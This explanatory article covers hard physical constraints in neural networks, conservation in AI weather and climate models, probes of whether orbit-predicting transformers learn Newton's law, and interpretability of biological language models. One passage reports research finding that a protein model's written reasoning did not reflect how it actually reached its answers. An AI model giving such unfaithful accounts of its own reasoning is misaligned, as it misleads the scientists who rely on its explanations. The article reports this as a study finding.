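An output layer can enforce some laws exactly. Suppose a model has to divide 9.0 tonnes of airborne dust among three particle sizes and predicts 3.0, 4.5 and 2.0 tonnes, which add up to 9.5. Projection replaces these predictions with the nearest three numbers that add up to 9.0. It does this by subtracting a third of the 0.5-tonne excess, about 0.167, from each, giving 2.833, 4.333 and 1.833.

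The same idea works for any set of linear constraints. If the inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ must satisfy $Ax + By = b$, the corrected outputs, as given in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), are

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - B^\top (BB^\top)^{-1}\left(B\hat{y} + Ax - b\right)$$

The last bracket is the violation, and the matrices in front of it divide the correction among the outputs. In the dust example, $B$ is a row of three ones, so $BB^\top$ is 3, while $b$ is 9.0 and $A$ is zero. The formula works only if no constraint repeats another. Nonlinear constraints generally need a numerical solver.

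The total is now right, but nothing shows which output was wrong. If the true masses are 3.0, 4.0 and 2.0, the model got only the second wrong. Projection makes the other two wrong as well, and the errors become −0.167, +0.333 and −0.167. A specialist who checks the total has no reason to suspect any of the three masses. The sum of squared errors still falls, from 0.25 to 0.167. Projection can never increase this sum if the true values satisfy the constraint, because the correction is perpendicular to the remaining error and Pythagoras's theorem applies.

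Other corrections distribute the error differently. *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022) also describes multiplying every output by the same factor, here 9.0 / 9.5, which changes the largest output most. A third version uses exponentials to keep every mass positive, whereas subtraction can make a small mass negative. *ENFORCE* (2025) describes completion methods, in which the network predicts only some of the outputs and solves the constraint for the rest. If it predicts the first two masses, the third must be 9.0 − 7.5 = 1.5. Subtraction gives a third mass of 1.833, multiplication gives 1.895 and completion gives 1.5, and all three conserve mass exactly.

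Developers can apply the projection only to finished predictions or include it throughout training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) recommends including it, because the network can then adapt to the correction, and warns that adding it afterwards may reduce accuracy. If the true values satisfy the law, adding it afterwards can't raise the total squared error, so the harm would be to individual outputs. Including the projection in training also has a drawback. Adding the same amount to all three raw outputs leaves the corrected ones unchanged, so the network no longer learns the right raw total, and a large correction is no longer a useful warning that something is wrong.

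### Deriving motion from a learned energy

In a Hamiltonian neural network, the law determines the form of the model. The network takes an object's position $q$ and momentum $p$ and outputs one number, $H(q,p)$, which stands for the energy. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, the energy is $H = (q^2 + p^2)/2$. The equations give $dq/dt = p$ and $dp/dt = -q$, so the spring always pulls the weight back towards the centre. The energy stays constant because its two sources of change cancel:

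$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

This cancellation works for any smooth function $H$, including a wrong one. If the network learns $H = q^2 + p^2$, the simulated weight conserves energy perfectly but bounces twice as fast as the real one. The design guarantees that some quantity stays constant, but the network must learn the correct quantity from the data. Conservation is also only approximate when a computer advances the motion in steps. If the real spring loses energy to friction, the constraint is false and this design can't describe the motion.

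Weather and climate researchers use a looser version of the idea. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, solves physical equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralGCM costs about six times as much to train as the purely learned models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

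### Weather models without built-in laws

Those two models, like most AI weather models, have no physical laws built in. They learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based simulation. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, then use that prediction as the next input. Training reduces the difference between their predictions and the record at each point on the map.

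An early climate emulator, *ACE* (2023), came fairly close to conserving air and water without any constraint. In the physics-based model it imitated, the total mass of dry air stayed constant. In ACE, the pressure exerted by dry air varied by up to 150 pascals, about 0.15% of normal surface pressure, but did not drift over the years. Its global water budget usually balanced to within 0.1 mm of rain a day, though the error reached 0.4 mm at times, compared with typical global rainfall of 3 mm a day. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), developers added hard constraints on both quantities in the next version, ACE2, because they needed simulations lasting a century.

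Kasteleyn and colleagues measured conservation in ten-day forecasts for every day of 2020. They also checked two approximate balances. Away from the equator, the force from pressure differences roughly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation on large-scale winds, so the pressure pattern nearly determines the wind. This is geostrophic balance. Hydrostatic balance is the balance between gravity and the upward push of pressure, and it links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature:

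$$\Phi_{500} - \Phi_{850} = R_d\,\bar{T}_v \ln\frac{850}{500}$$

The left side is the difference in height between the levels where the pressure is 500 and 850 hectopascals, multiplied by gravity. $R_d$ is a gas constant, and $\bar{T}_v$ is the layer's average temperature, adjusted for moisture. One degree of warming thickens the layer by about 15.5 metres. AI models predict height and temperature as separate outputs, so the two can be inconsistent.

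| Ten-day forecasts | HRES (physics-based) | NeuralGCM (hybrid) | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in dry air (% per day) | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | −0.0031 | +0.0023 |
| Drift in water, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.18 | −0.27 |
| Drift in energy, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.010 | +0.003 | −0.002 | −0.018 |
| Geostrophic imbalance beyond ERA5's (m/s) | +0.17 | −0.50 | +2.08 | +1.76 |
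| Hydrostatic imbalance beyond ERA5's (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −11.9 | −19.5 | −12.3 |

Pangu-Weather's atmosphere dried out by nearly 3% over ten days, while GraphCast's became wetter. The hybrid model conserved best overall, but its dry-air figure is weak evidence because the calculation took surface pressure, which largely determines the mass of the air, from ERA5. HRES, a leading European forecasting system, also lost water, and its energy drifted more than GraphCast's, so solving physical equations evidently doesn't guarantee that a model conserves either.

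The last row shows why a smaller violation isn't always better. All four models were closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5 was. For the AI models, Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, since training on average error favours blurred forecasts. Part of ERA5's imbalance comes from how its data were processed. The real atmosphere also departs from these balances, for example in storms, so a hard constraint that imposed them exactly would be false.

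### Physical consistency and forecast skill

Models that forecast accurately usually reproduce physical structure well too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*ExtremePhysBench*, 2026) compared seven forecasting systems on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, heavy rains and tropical cyclones. They calculated 25 physical quantities, such as the rate at which winds concentrate moisture over a region, and scored each forecast on its agreement with the ERA5 reanalysis. The rankings by physical score and by ordinary error had a correlation of 0.89, or 0.70 for cyclones alone. The two measures could disagree more in individual cases. For the cyclone Meari, the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were within 10% of each other on all 15 basic measures, but their physical scores differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

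GFS, an American system that solves the equations of physics, had the lowest overall score, 26.8. The AI models scored between 35.5 and 46.0. A forecast can obey every physical law and still score badly if its weather differs from ERA5's, so the low score doesn't mean that GFS breaks more laws. The AI models had trained on ERA5 and started from it, while GFS started from its own estimate of the weather. When the researchers scored GFS against its own later estimates, its score rose to 30.3, so the choice of reference explains some of the gap but not most of it.

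Failing to reproduce some physics may even help a model's forecasts. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences in starting conditions grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI models lack this rapid early growth. They also trained a model to predict past weather from present weather, and it remained skilful up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. Running the equations of physics backwards fails almost at once, because processes such as friction destroy information about the past and small errors grow very quickly.

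Their explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model can learn the average influence of these motions on large weather systems without reproducing their rapid errors. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like one but was skilful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add errors, so this comparison alone can't show that realism reduces accuracy. Better evidence comes from a simple simulated system, where the researchers controlled what the data left out. There, models trained on complete data behaved more like the true equations but forecast the large-scale variables about seven times worse.

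Models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one have similar gaps. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on a single five-day period. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of wind energy at each scale but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. The hybrid NeuralGCM reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at smaller scales.

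### Responses to artificial disturbances

A model can predict well without having learned the law behind its data, as the planetary-orbit experiments in the next section show. One way to test whether it has learned the law is to disturb the model and compare its response with what physics predicts. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added steady heating over the tropics to Pangu-Weather. The model produced the wind pattern that classical theory predicts near the heat, along with large waves that spread towards the poles. Its responses were realistic in all four experiments, none of which resembled the training data.

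*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (Diggikar, Halem and Raman, 2026) tested whether correcting one variable improves a model's forecasts of the others. The researchers let four models run freely for 30 days, until the forecasts bore little relation to the real weather. Over the next 30 days, they replaced one variable, such as temperature, with its true values every six hours. Because temperature, pressure and wind are physically linked, the other fields should then move towards the truth. On the researchers' measure of this effect, Prithvi WxC scored 52.2%, Aurora 46.2%, FourCastNet 42.6% and GraphCast 20.5%. Inserting true temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere made GraphCast unstable, a weakness that its ordinary forecasts had not revealed, and the researchers had to leave out the top 11 levels.

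Disturbances matter even more for climate models, because their users want to know what would happen under conditions that have never occurred. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, studied a version of ACE2 trained on ERA5. Given the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, it reproduced the warming of the land since 1981. When they held carbon dioxide fixed and kept the observed sea temperatures, the warming disappeared. In physics-based models, the sea temperatures alone produce about two-thirds of the warming (0.60°C out of 0.90°C by 2014). Carbon dioxide and sea temperature had risen together in the training data, so the emulator could match the record while relying on carbon dioxide where it should have relied mostly on sea temperature.

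The same study found that another emulator, cBottle-1-3, reproduced the regular reversal of winds high above the equator almost perfectly during its training period, with a correlation of 0.98. In the following decade, the correlation fell to −0.1. The model had apparently reproduced the record of the winds without learning what makes them reverse.

Exact conservation did not prevent such mistakes. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier versions of ACE2 that conserved dry air and moisture by construction. One predicted that the land would cool if the whole sea surface warmed. In the other, the atmosphere reached its final state almost immediately after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. That change takes years in the physics-based model because the ocean warms slowly. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven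 Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) found that adding moisture conservation to the original ACE was not enough to correct how rainfall and evaporation respond in the first days after such an increase.

Clark and colleagues solved the problem mainly by changing the training data. They ran new physics-based simulations in which carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days, independently of the sea temperature. This was in effect an intervention on carbon dioxide, so a model could distinguish its effect from that of a warmer sea. A model trained on a mixture of old and new simulations handled both kinds of change, although it used about 25% fewer samples than either earlier version. This approach requires a trusted physics-based model to generate the data, and the emulator inherits that model's errors.

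A built-in physical solver can also help. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compared AI climate models in simulations with the sea 2 or 4 degrees warmer. The models disagreed far more in these simulations than in those of the recent past. A version of NeuralGCM, which has such a solver, was among the closest to the expected result, in which the land warms more than the sea. But so was DLESyM, which is purely learned, so a model can respond plausibly without a solver.

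### What a guarantee makes interpretable

ACE2 is guaranteed to conserve dry air, but as with a monotonic network, the guarantee covers only one property and the rest of the computation remains opaque. *ACE2* (2024) reports that four models trained the same way from different random starting weights could differ significantly in the accuracy of their climates. All four obeyed the same conservation laws, so the laws did not help in choosing between them.

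The correction can also hide where an error arose. To conserve energy, Clark and colleagues' new model changes the temperature by the same amount everywhere on Earth after each step. If the network creates too much heat over the Pacific, the correction restores the global total by cooling the Sahara as well, so the final temperatures don't show where the excess came from.

A physical law that isn't built into a model can be more informative than one that is, because a violation warns that the model is going wrong. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs of the weather model FourCastNet 3 far beyond its usual two weeks, all of which eventually broke down. The researchers calculated the thickness of each layer of air twice, once from the predicted heights and once from the predicted temperature and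 humidity. In every run, the two results differed by more than a fixed threshold at least 58 days before the breakdown. At that point, the median error in global surface temperature was only 0.06°C, so checking average temperatures would have revealed little.

They then used the law to correct the model. Once the disagreement passed the threshold, their program moved the heights in the upper atmosphere towards balance at every step, and limited extreme winds over the tropics and extreme surface temperatures. All 40 corrected runs, including 20 from a second starting year, stayed stable for two years, while all 40 uncorrected runs failed. The program adjusted the heights rather than the temperature or humidity, although the disagreement doesn't indicate which was wrong. In single trials on five other models, a similar correction helped four and failed to stabilise the fifth.

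These checks all concern a model's outputs. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) looked for geostrophic balance inside the weather models GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Each model passes its data through a series of processing blocks, and a decoder then turns the result into a weather map. The researchers trained a linear conversion for each intermediate stage so that the decoder could turn that stage into a map too. Large-scale winds and pressures were in balance at every stage, and smaller features came into balance in the later blocks. This is closer to a test of the computation than a check on the final forecast is, but the decoder may supply some of the balance. When the researchers skipped all the processing blocks, the decoder did more than return the original weather, so it clearly does part of the forecasting.

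## Testing whether a trained network has learned a known law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict planetary positions very precisely. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and each planet, and his laws also apply to motions that are not orbits. Both methods predict almost the same position for Mars next month, so a neural network that predicts orbits accurately may be computing forces, fitting ellipses or using a method that no physicist would recognise, which is another case of model multiplicity. Developers know that a network's outputs obey a law if they built the law into it, but after training an ordinary network on data, they have to check whether its outputs do.

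### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a test for foundation models, which developers train on a large general dataset and then adapt to other tasks. A few examples of a new task don't determine the answer in every other case, so an adapted network has to extrapolate. Its inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to follow when extrapolating. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics from orbits should extrapolate in line with those mechanics when adapted to new tasks about orbits.

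The tester begins by specifying the state $\phi(x)$ of each input $x$, which is everything about the input that matters according to the law. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. She then generates many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and adapts a fresh copy of the network to each. Several rules may fit the few examples in a dataset $D$, so there is no single correct prediction for other inputs. The probe instead measures whether the predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ follow the state. For yes-or-no outputs, it uses two scores:

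$$\text{R-IB} = P\left(\hat{m}_D(X) = \hat{m}_D(X') \mid \phi(X) = \phi(X')\right)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\left(\hat{m}_D(X) = \hat{m}_D(X') \mid \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\right)$$

R-IB ("respecting state") is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB ("distinguishing state") is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions. Both are averages over pairs of inputs and over datasets.

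A small version of one of their test problems shows how the scores work. A walker starts at position 1 on a line with two positions and can step right, step left or stay. The routes "stay" and "right, left" end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2. Each dataset gives each position a random label of 0 or 1, and each route takes the label of the position where it ends. The network is trained on the labels for "stay" and "right, stay". The table lists the predictions of three possible networks for "stay", "right, left", "right" and "right, stay", in that order.

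| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | Follows position | Follows number of moves | Always predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The network that follows the number of moves fits both of its training examples in every dataset. But its predictions for "stay" and "right, left" agree in only two of the four datasets, and the same is true of "right" and "right, stay", so its R-IB is 0.5. Four pairs of routes end at different positions. The network's predictions always agree for two of these pairs and agree half the time for the other two, so the overall agreement is 75% and its D-IB is 0.25. The probe needs both scores because the network that always predicts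 0 has a perfect R-IB.

Even the network that follows position has a D-IB of only 0.5, because two random labels are the same half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore report rescaled scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also score only inputs outside the small datasets, which would be impractical with only four routes. For continuous quantities such as distance, they compare the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle's predictions for two inputs are close, the network's predictions for them should be close too.

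### Accurate orbits without a law of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. This gave 20 billion tokens, the units in which a network reads a sequence. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the true positions. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

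The researchers then adapted the network to 100 small datasets in which each output was a weighted sum of the quantities in the state. Its predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state. They also tried to teach it forces by giving it the true force on each planet at 1% of the recorded points in our solar system, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle given the true state did well with the same sample, so the sample was large enough for a model that extrapolated correctly.

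To describe the rule behind the network's predictions, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Their program, PySR, builds candidate formulas from variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. It scores each candidate by comparing it with the next simpler one and dividing the gain in accuracy by the added complexity, so a longer formula has to fit much better to score highest.

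The researchers adapted the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They ran the search on its predictions for five samples of other systems, using the two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ as variables. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The search instead returned five different formulas, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of them did not contain the distance. The search recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

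Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law is strong, but the five formulas are weak evidence of what it uses instead. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, and the formula will then change from one sample to the next.

One could object that the task was unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a network that sees only positions can't work out that mass, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on it. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, so that each body's motion depended noticeably on the other's mass. This transformer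 did about as badly, and the search returned $m_1 e^{-r}$.

They also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each model received a planet's coordinates and ten true forces per solar system, and had to fill in the other forces without being told what the numbers were. Most results were poor. Current models are much stronger, and a model can know Newton's law without recognising unlabelled numbers as forces, so this small test provides little evidence about them.

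### Legal moves without the board

The probe gave similar results for the walker on longer lines and for Othello, a board game with 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on sequences of moves, and in Othello more than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal. On a line with five positions, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored best, with 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

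The networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal next. For the transformer, the score for distinguishing two boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. When the researchers adapted a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. This makes sense because the original training rewarded only predicting moves.

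However, the scores don't capture everything a network has learned. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse overall than the trained one. Yet when Vafa and colleagues taught both to predict which player had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. For each network, they also divided the rate at which its predictions agreed for inputs in the same state by the rate for inputs in different states. Across the networks, this ratio was correlated with performance on three such tasks, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

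### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network had failed because of how its designers set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. Such a network starts with a random representation of each token, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its token representations had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions so poorly can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

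The obvious remedy is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. With ordinary numbers, small errors build up quickly because each prediction becomes an input to the next, and a simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly off into space. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. Ordinary numbers then gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tried.

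Even so, the network did not compute forces precisely until they also limited how many past positions it could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the displacement due to the gravitational acceleration $a$. For example, suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit at distance 1 from its sun, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its horizontal coordinate was 0.9801 one step ago and is now 1. A straight line would take it to 1.0199. Gravity changes this by −1 × 0.2² = −0.04, which gives 0.9799, close to the true value of 0.9801.

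A network given only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the acceleration to predict well. Given 100 positions, it can compute the shape of the ellipse and continue along it. To find out which method their networks used, Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, fitted to reproduce a known quantity.

| Positions available to the network | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
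|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these two window lengths, the networks shifted gradually from force towards ellipse. Longer windows also gave more accurate forecasts, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

These results show that a transformer can learn to represent forces without a built-in equation for them. But the task was easier than the original. Each simulation had one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so the acceleration depended only on position, and the experiment couldn't show whether a network had learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes instead of repeating the inductive bias probe. They chose a window of two because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two positions. That is much weaker domain knowledge than the law of gravitation, but someone looking for an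 unknown law might not have it.

The ellipse-fitting network also agrees with a known law, Kepler's, so an astronomer who tested only for ellipses would have accepted it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network has to compute forces to handle situations far outside its training data.

### Recovering gravitation from real orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of real positions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network had much more physics built into it than the transformers did. For each pair of bodies, it calculated an interaction whose effects on the two bodies were always equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. It then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by a number that it learned for that body. This number plays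 the role of mass in Newton's second law.

After training, Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to 500 outputs of the part of the network that calculated interactions. The highest-scoring formula, out of more than 100 million candidates, had the form of Newton's law. When they put this formula into the network and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

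This formula is better evidence about a network's computation than the five formulas from the transformer. Lemos and colleagues analysed a part of their network that they had designed to act as a force, and every prediction passed through it. The transformer had no such part, so Vafa and colleagues could fit formulas only to the outputs it gave after they adapted it to a new task. Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because they had built in the other laws and assumed that space has no preferred direction.

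### Whether a network uses what a probe can read

A linear probe can show that a quantity is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses the quantity or correctly predicts how it changes. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied systems that convert observations into an internal state and predict how each action will change it. They call such a system faithful if its internal state preserves the true state of the environment and its predictions match the internal state that it later infers from new observations.

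One demonstration used a simulated cart that must swing up a pole and balance it. The controller had a perfect description of the current state, but noise was added to its predictions of the next one. A probe could still read the state perfectly, while the controller's performance fell. In the same work, tests of the trained system TD-MPC2 on 30 control tasks found no correlation between how well it did a task and how accurately it predicted its own internal state 30 steps ahead. Neither a readable state nor success at a task therefore shows that a system has learned how its environment works.

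The two-position orbit network probably uses the force, because accurate prediction requires something equivalent to it. An $R^2$ of 0.9 for force is much weaker evidence that the 100-position network uses it, since the force is related to the shape of the orbit and can be partly readable for that reason alone. A direct test would be to alter the activations that represent the force and see whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

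The inductive bias probe avoids this problem by looking at predictions, but it can test only a law that somebody has proposed, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A low score doesn't show what the network has learned instead. When the state is continuous, the score also depends on how the tester writes the law. The orbit datasets used weighted sums of positions, velocities and masses. A network that represented the same orbits by the size and shape of their ellipses might extrapolate such sums badly, even if its representation contained nearly the same information.

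### Matching internal features to catalogued biology

Biology has few laws as simple as Newton's, but it has large catalogues of known facts. The Swiss-Prot database, for example, records which parts of a protein bind other molecules, which carry out chemical reactions, and which belong to known families. Researchers use such catalogues to check protein language models, which learn from the amino-acid sequences of millions of proteins.

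The individual units of these networks, called neurons, usually respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations $x$ at each amino acid as a sum of a few components:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activations, $f_i(x)$ is its strength at that amino acid, and $b$ is a constant. There are thousands of possible components, called features, but training keeps most of their strengths at zero for any one amino acid.

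Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, developed a way to match these features to Swiss-Prot. They treat a feature as a detector that is on or off at each amino acid and compare it with each catalogued concept. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept, recall is the share of the concept that the feature finds, and the two combine into a single score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

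One of Simon and Zou's features responds to two positions in a region found in enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. It never responded outside that region in the test set, so its precision was 1. But the region is hundreds of amino acids long and the feature covered only 1.1% of it, which would give an $F_1$ of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by region, counting a region as detected if the feature responds anywhere in it. The feature responded in all 45 regions, so its $F_1$ rose to 1. This adjustment is sensible for a feature that detects key positions, but it means that a high score doesn't show that a feature covers a whole concept.

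A feature or neuron counted as matching a concept if its $F_1$ was above 0.5. Up to 2,548 features in a layer of the protein model ESM-2 matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Repeating the procedure with the model's weights shuffled produced no matching features, so the matches must come from what the model had learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) describes the same kind of scoring for a model of human DNA, using the places where gene-controlling proteins attach to the DNA.

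Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, applied a similar test to a language model they had trained to predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions about them. They labelled a feature only if it predicted a catalogued concept in new proteins better than the features of an untrained autoencoder did. This rule labelled 13.7% of the model's features, against 1.1% for the untrained autoencoder. The representation the model received as input from a separate protein model had a higher share of labelled features (21.3%), but most of them only recognised protein families. This input representation had features for 7 of 69 types of active site, the part of an enzyme where the reaction takes place, while the trained model had features for 19. The share of labelled features is therefore a poor measure of how much useful biology a model contains.

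Lu and colleagues note that these labels are descriptions, because they did not switch any of the features on or off. They did intervene on the model in other experiments. They took 1,037 enzymes that the model had correctly classified as able to speed up a chemical reaction, and replaced the amino acids in and next to the active site. The model then gave the same answer for only 67% of them, compared with 97% when the researchers replaced the same number of amino acids at random. Restoring the model's original activations at the active site raised the figure to 96%. So for about a third of the enzymes, the answer depended on the amino acids a biochemist would point to. For the others, the model must have had enough evidence elsewhere in the protein.

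The model's written reasoning was less reliable. The model might write that a protein binds zinc at a particular amino acid. When the researchers erased the stored activations for the amino acids cited in such a statement, the model still made the statement 93% of the time. The reasoning might convince a biologist, and might be correct about the protein, but it wouldn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

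Even features that match a catalogue and affect a model's outputs may not represent causes. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, analysed Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. For each feature, he checked whether the 20 genes that activated it most included unusually many from a catalogued group, such as the genes involved in cell division. They did for 52% of the features in Geneformer and 31% in scGPT. He also switched off 50 of the matched features in Geneformer, one at a time. This typically changed the predictions for genes in the feature's group more than twice as much as those for other genes.

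Kendiukhov then used laboratory experiments that had reduced the activity of one gene at a time, including 48 genes that control others. If the model had learned which genes these 48 control, reducing one of them should specifically affect its features for the genes that one controls. This happened for only 3 of the 48, and for 5 when he trained the autoencoder on cells from several tissues. He concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. A catalogue of gene groups can't reveal this gap, because a group can be correct regardless of which genes in it control the others.

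A match can also fail to carry over to new data. Evo 2, a DNA model, has a feature that its developers had linked to prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. According to *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, this feature responded cleanly to them in some genomes but was noisy or responded to something else in others. A detector based on the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.

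Other evidence supports the labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that when a mutation silences matched features at more positions in a protein, the protein tends to lose more function in laboratory tests. The features had not been trained on those laboratory results, so this agreement tests the labels more strongly than another comparison with the catalogue would.

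### Features that match nothing

More than 80% of Simon and Zou's features had no match in the catalogue, and the same was true of 86% of the features in Lu and colleagues' trained model. Some of these may detect real but unrecorded biology. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* points out that a leading catalogue of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that unmatched features that help predict a protein's properties may have a role in unknown mechanisms.

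But an unmatched feature could also be a fragment of a known concept, a statistical quirk of the training data or a by-product of the autoencoder. The catalogue isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. A missing entry also doesn't show that the feature is a mistake, because it usually means that nobody has looked.

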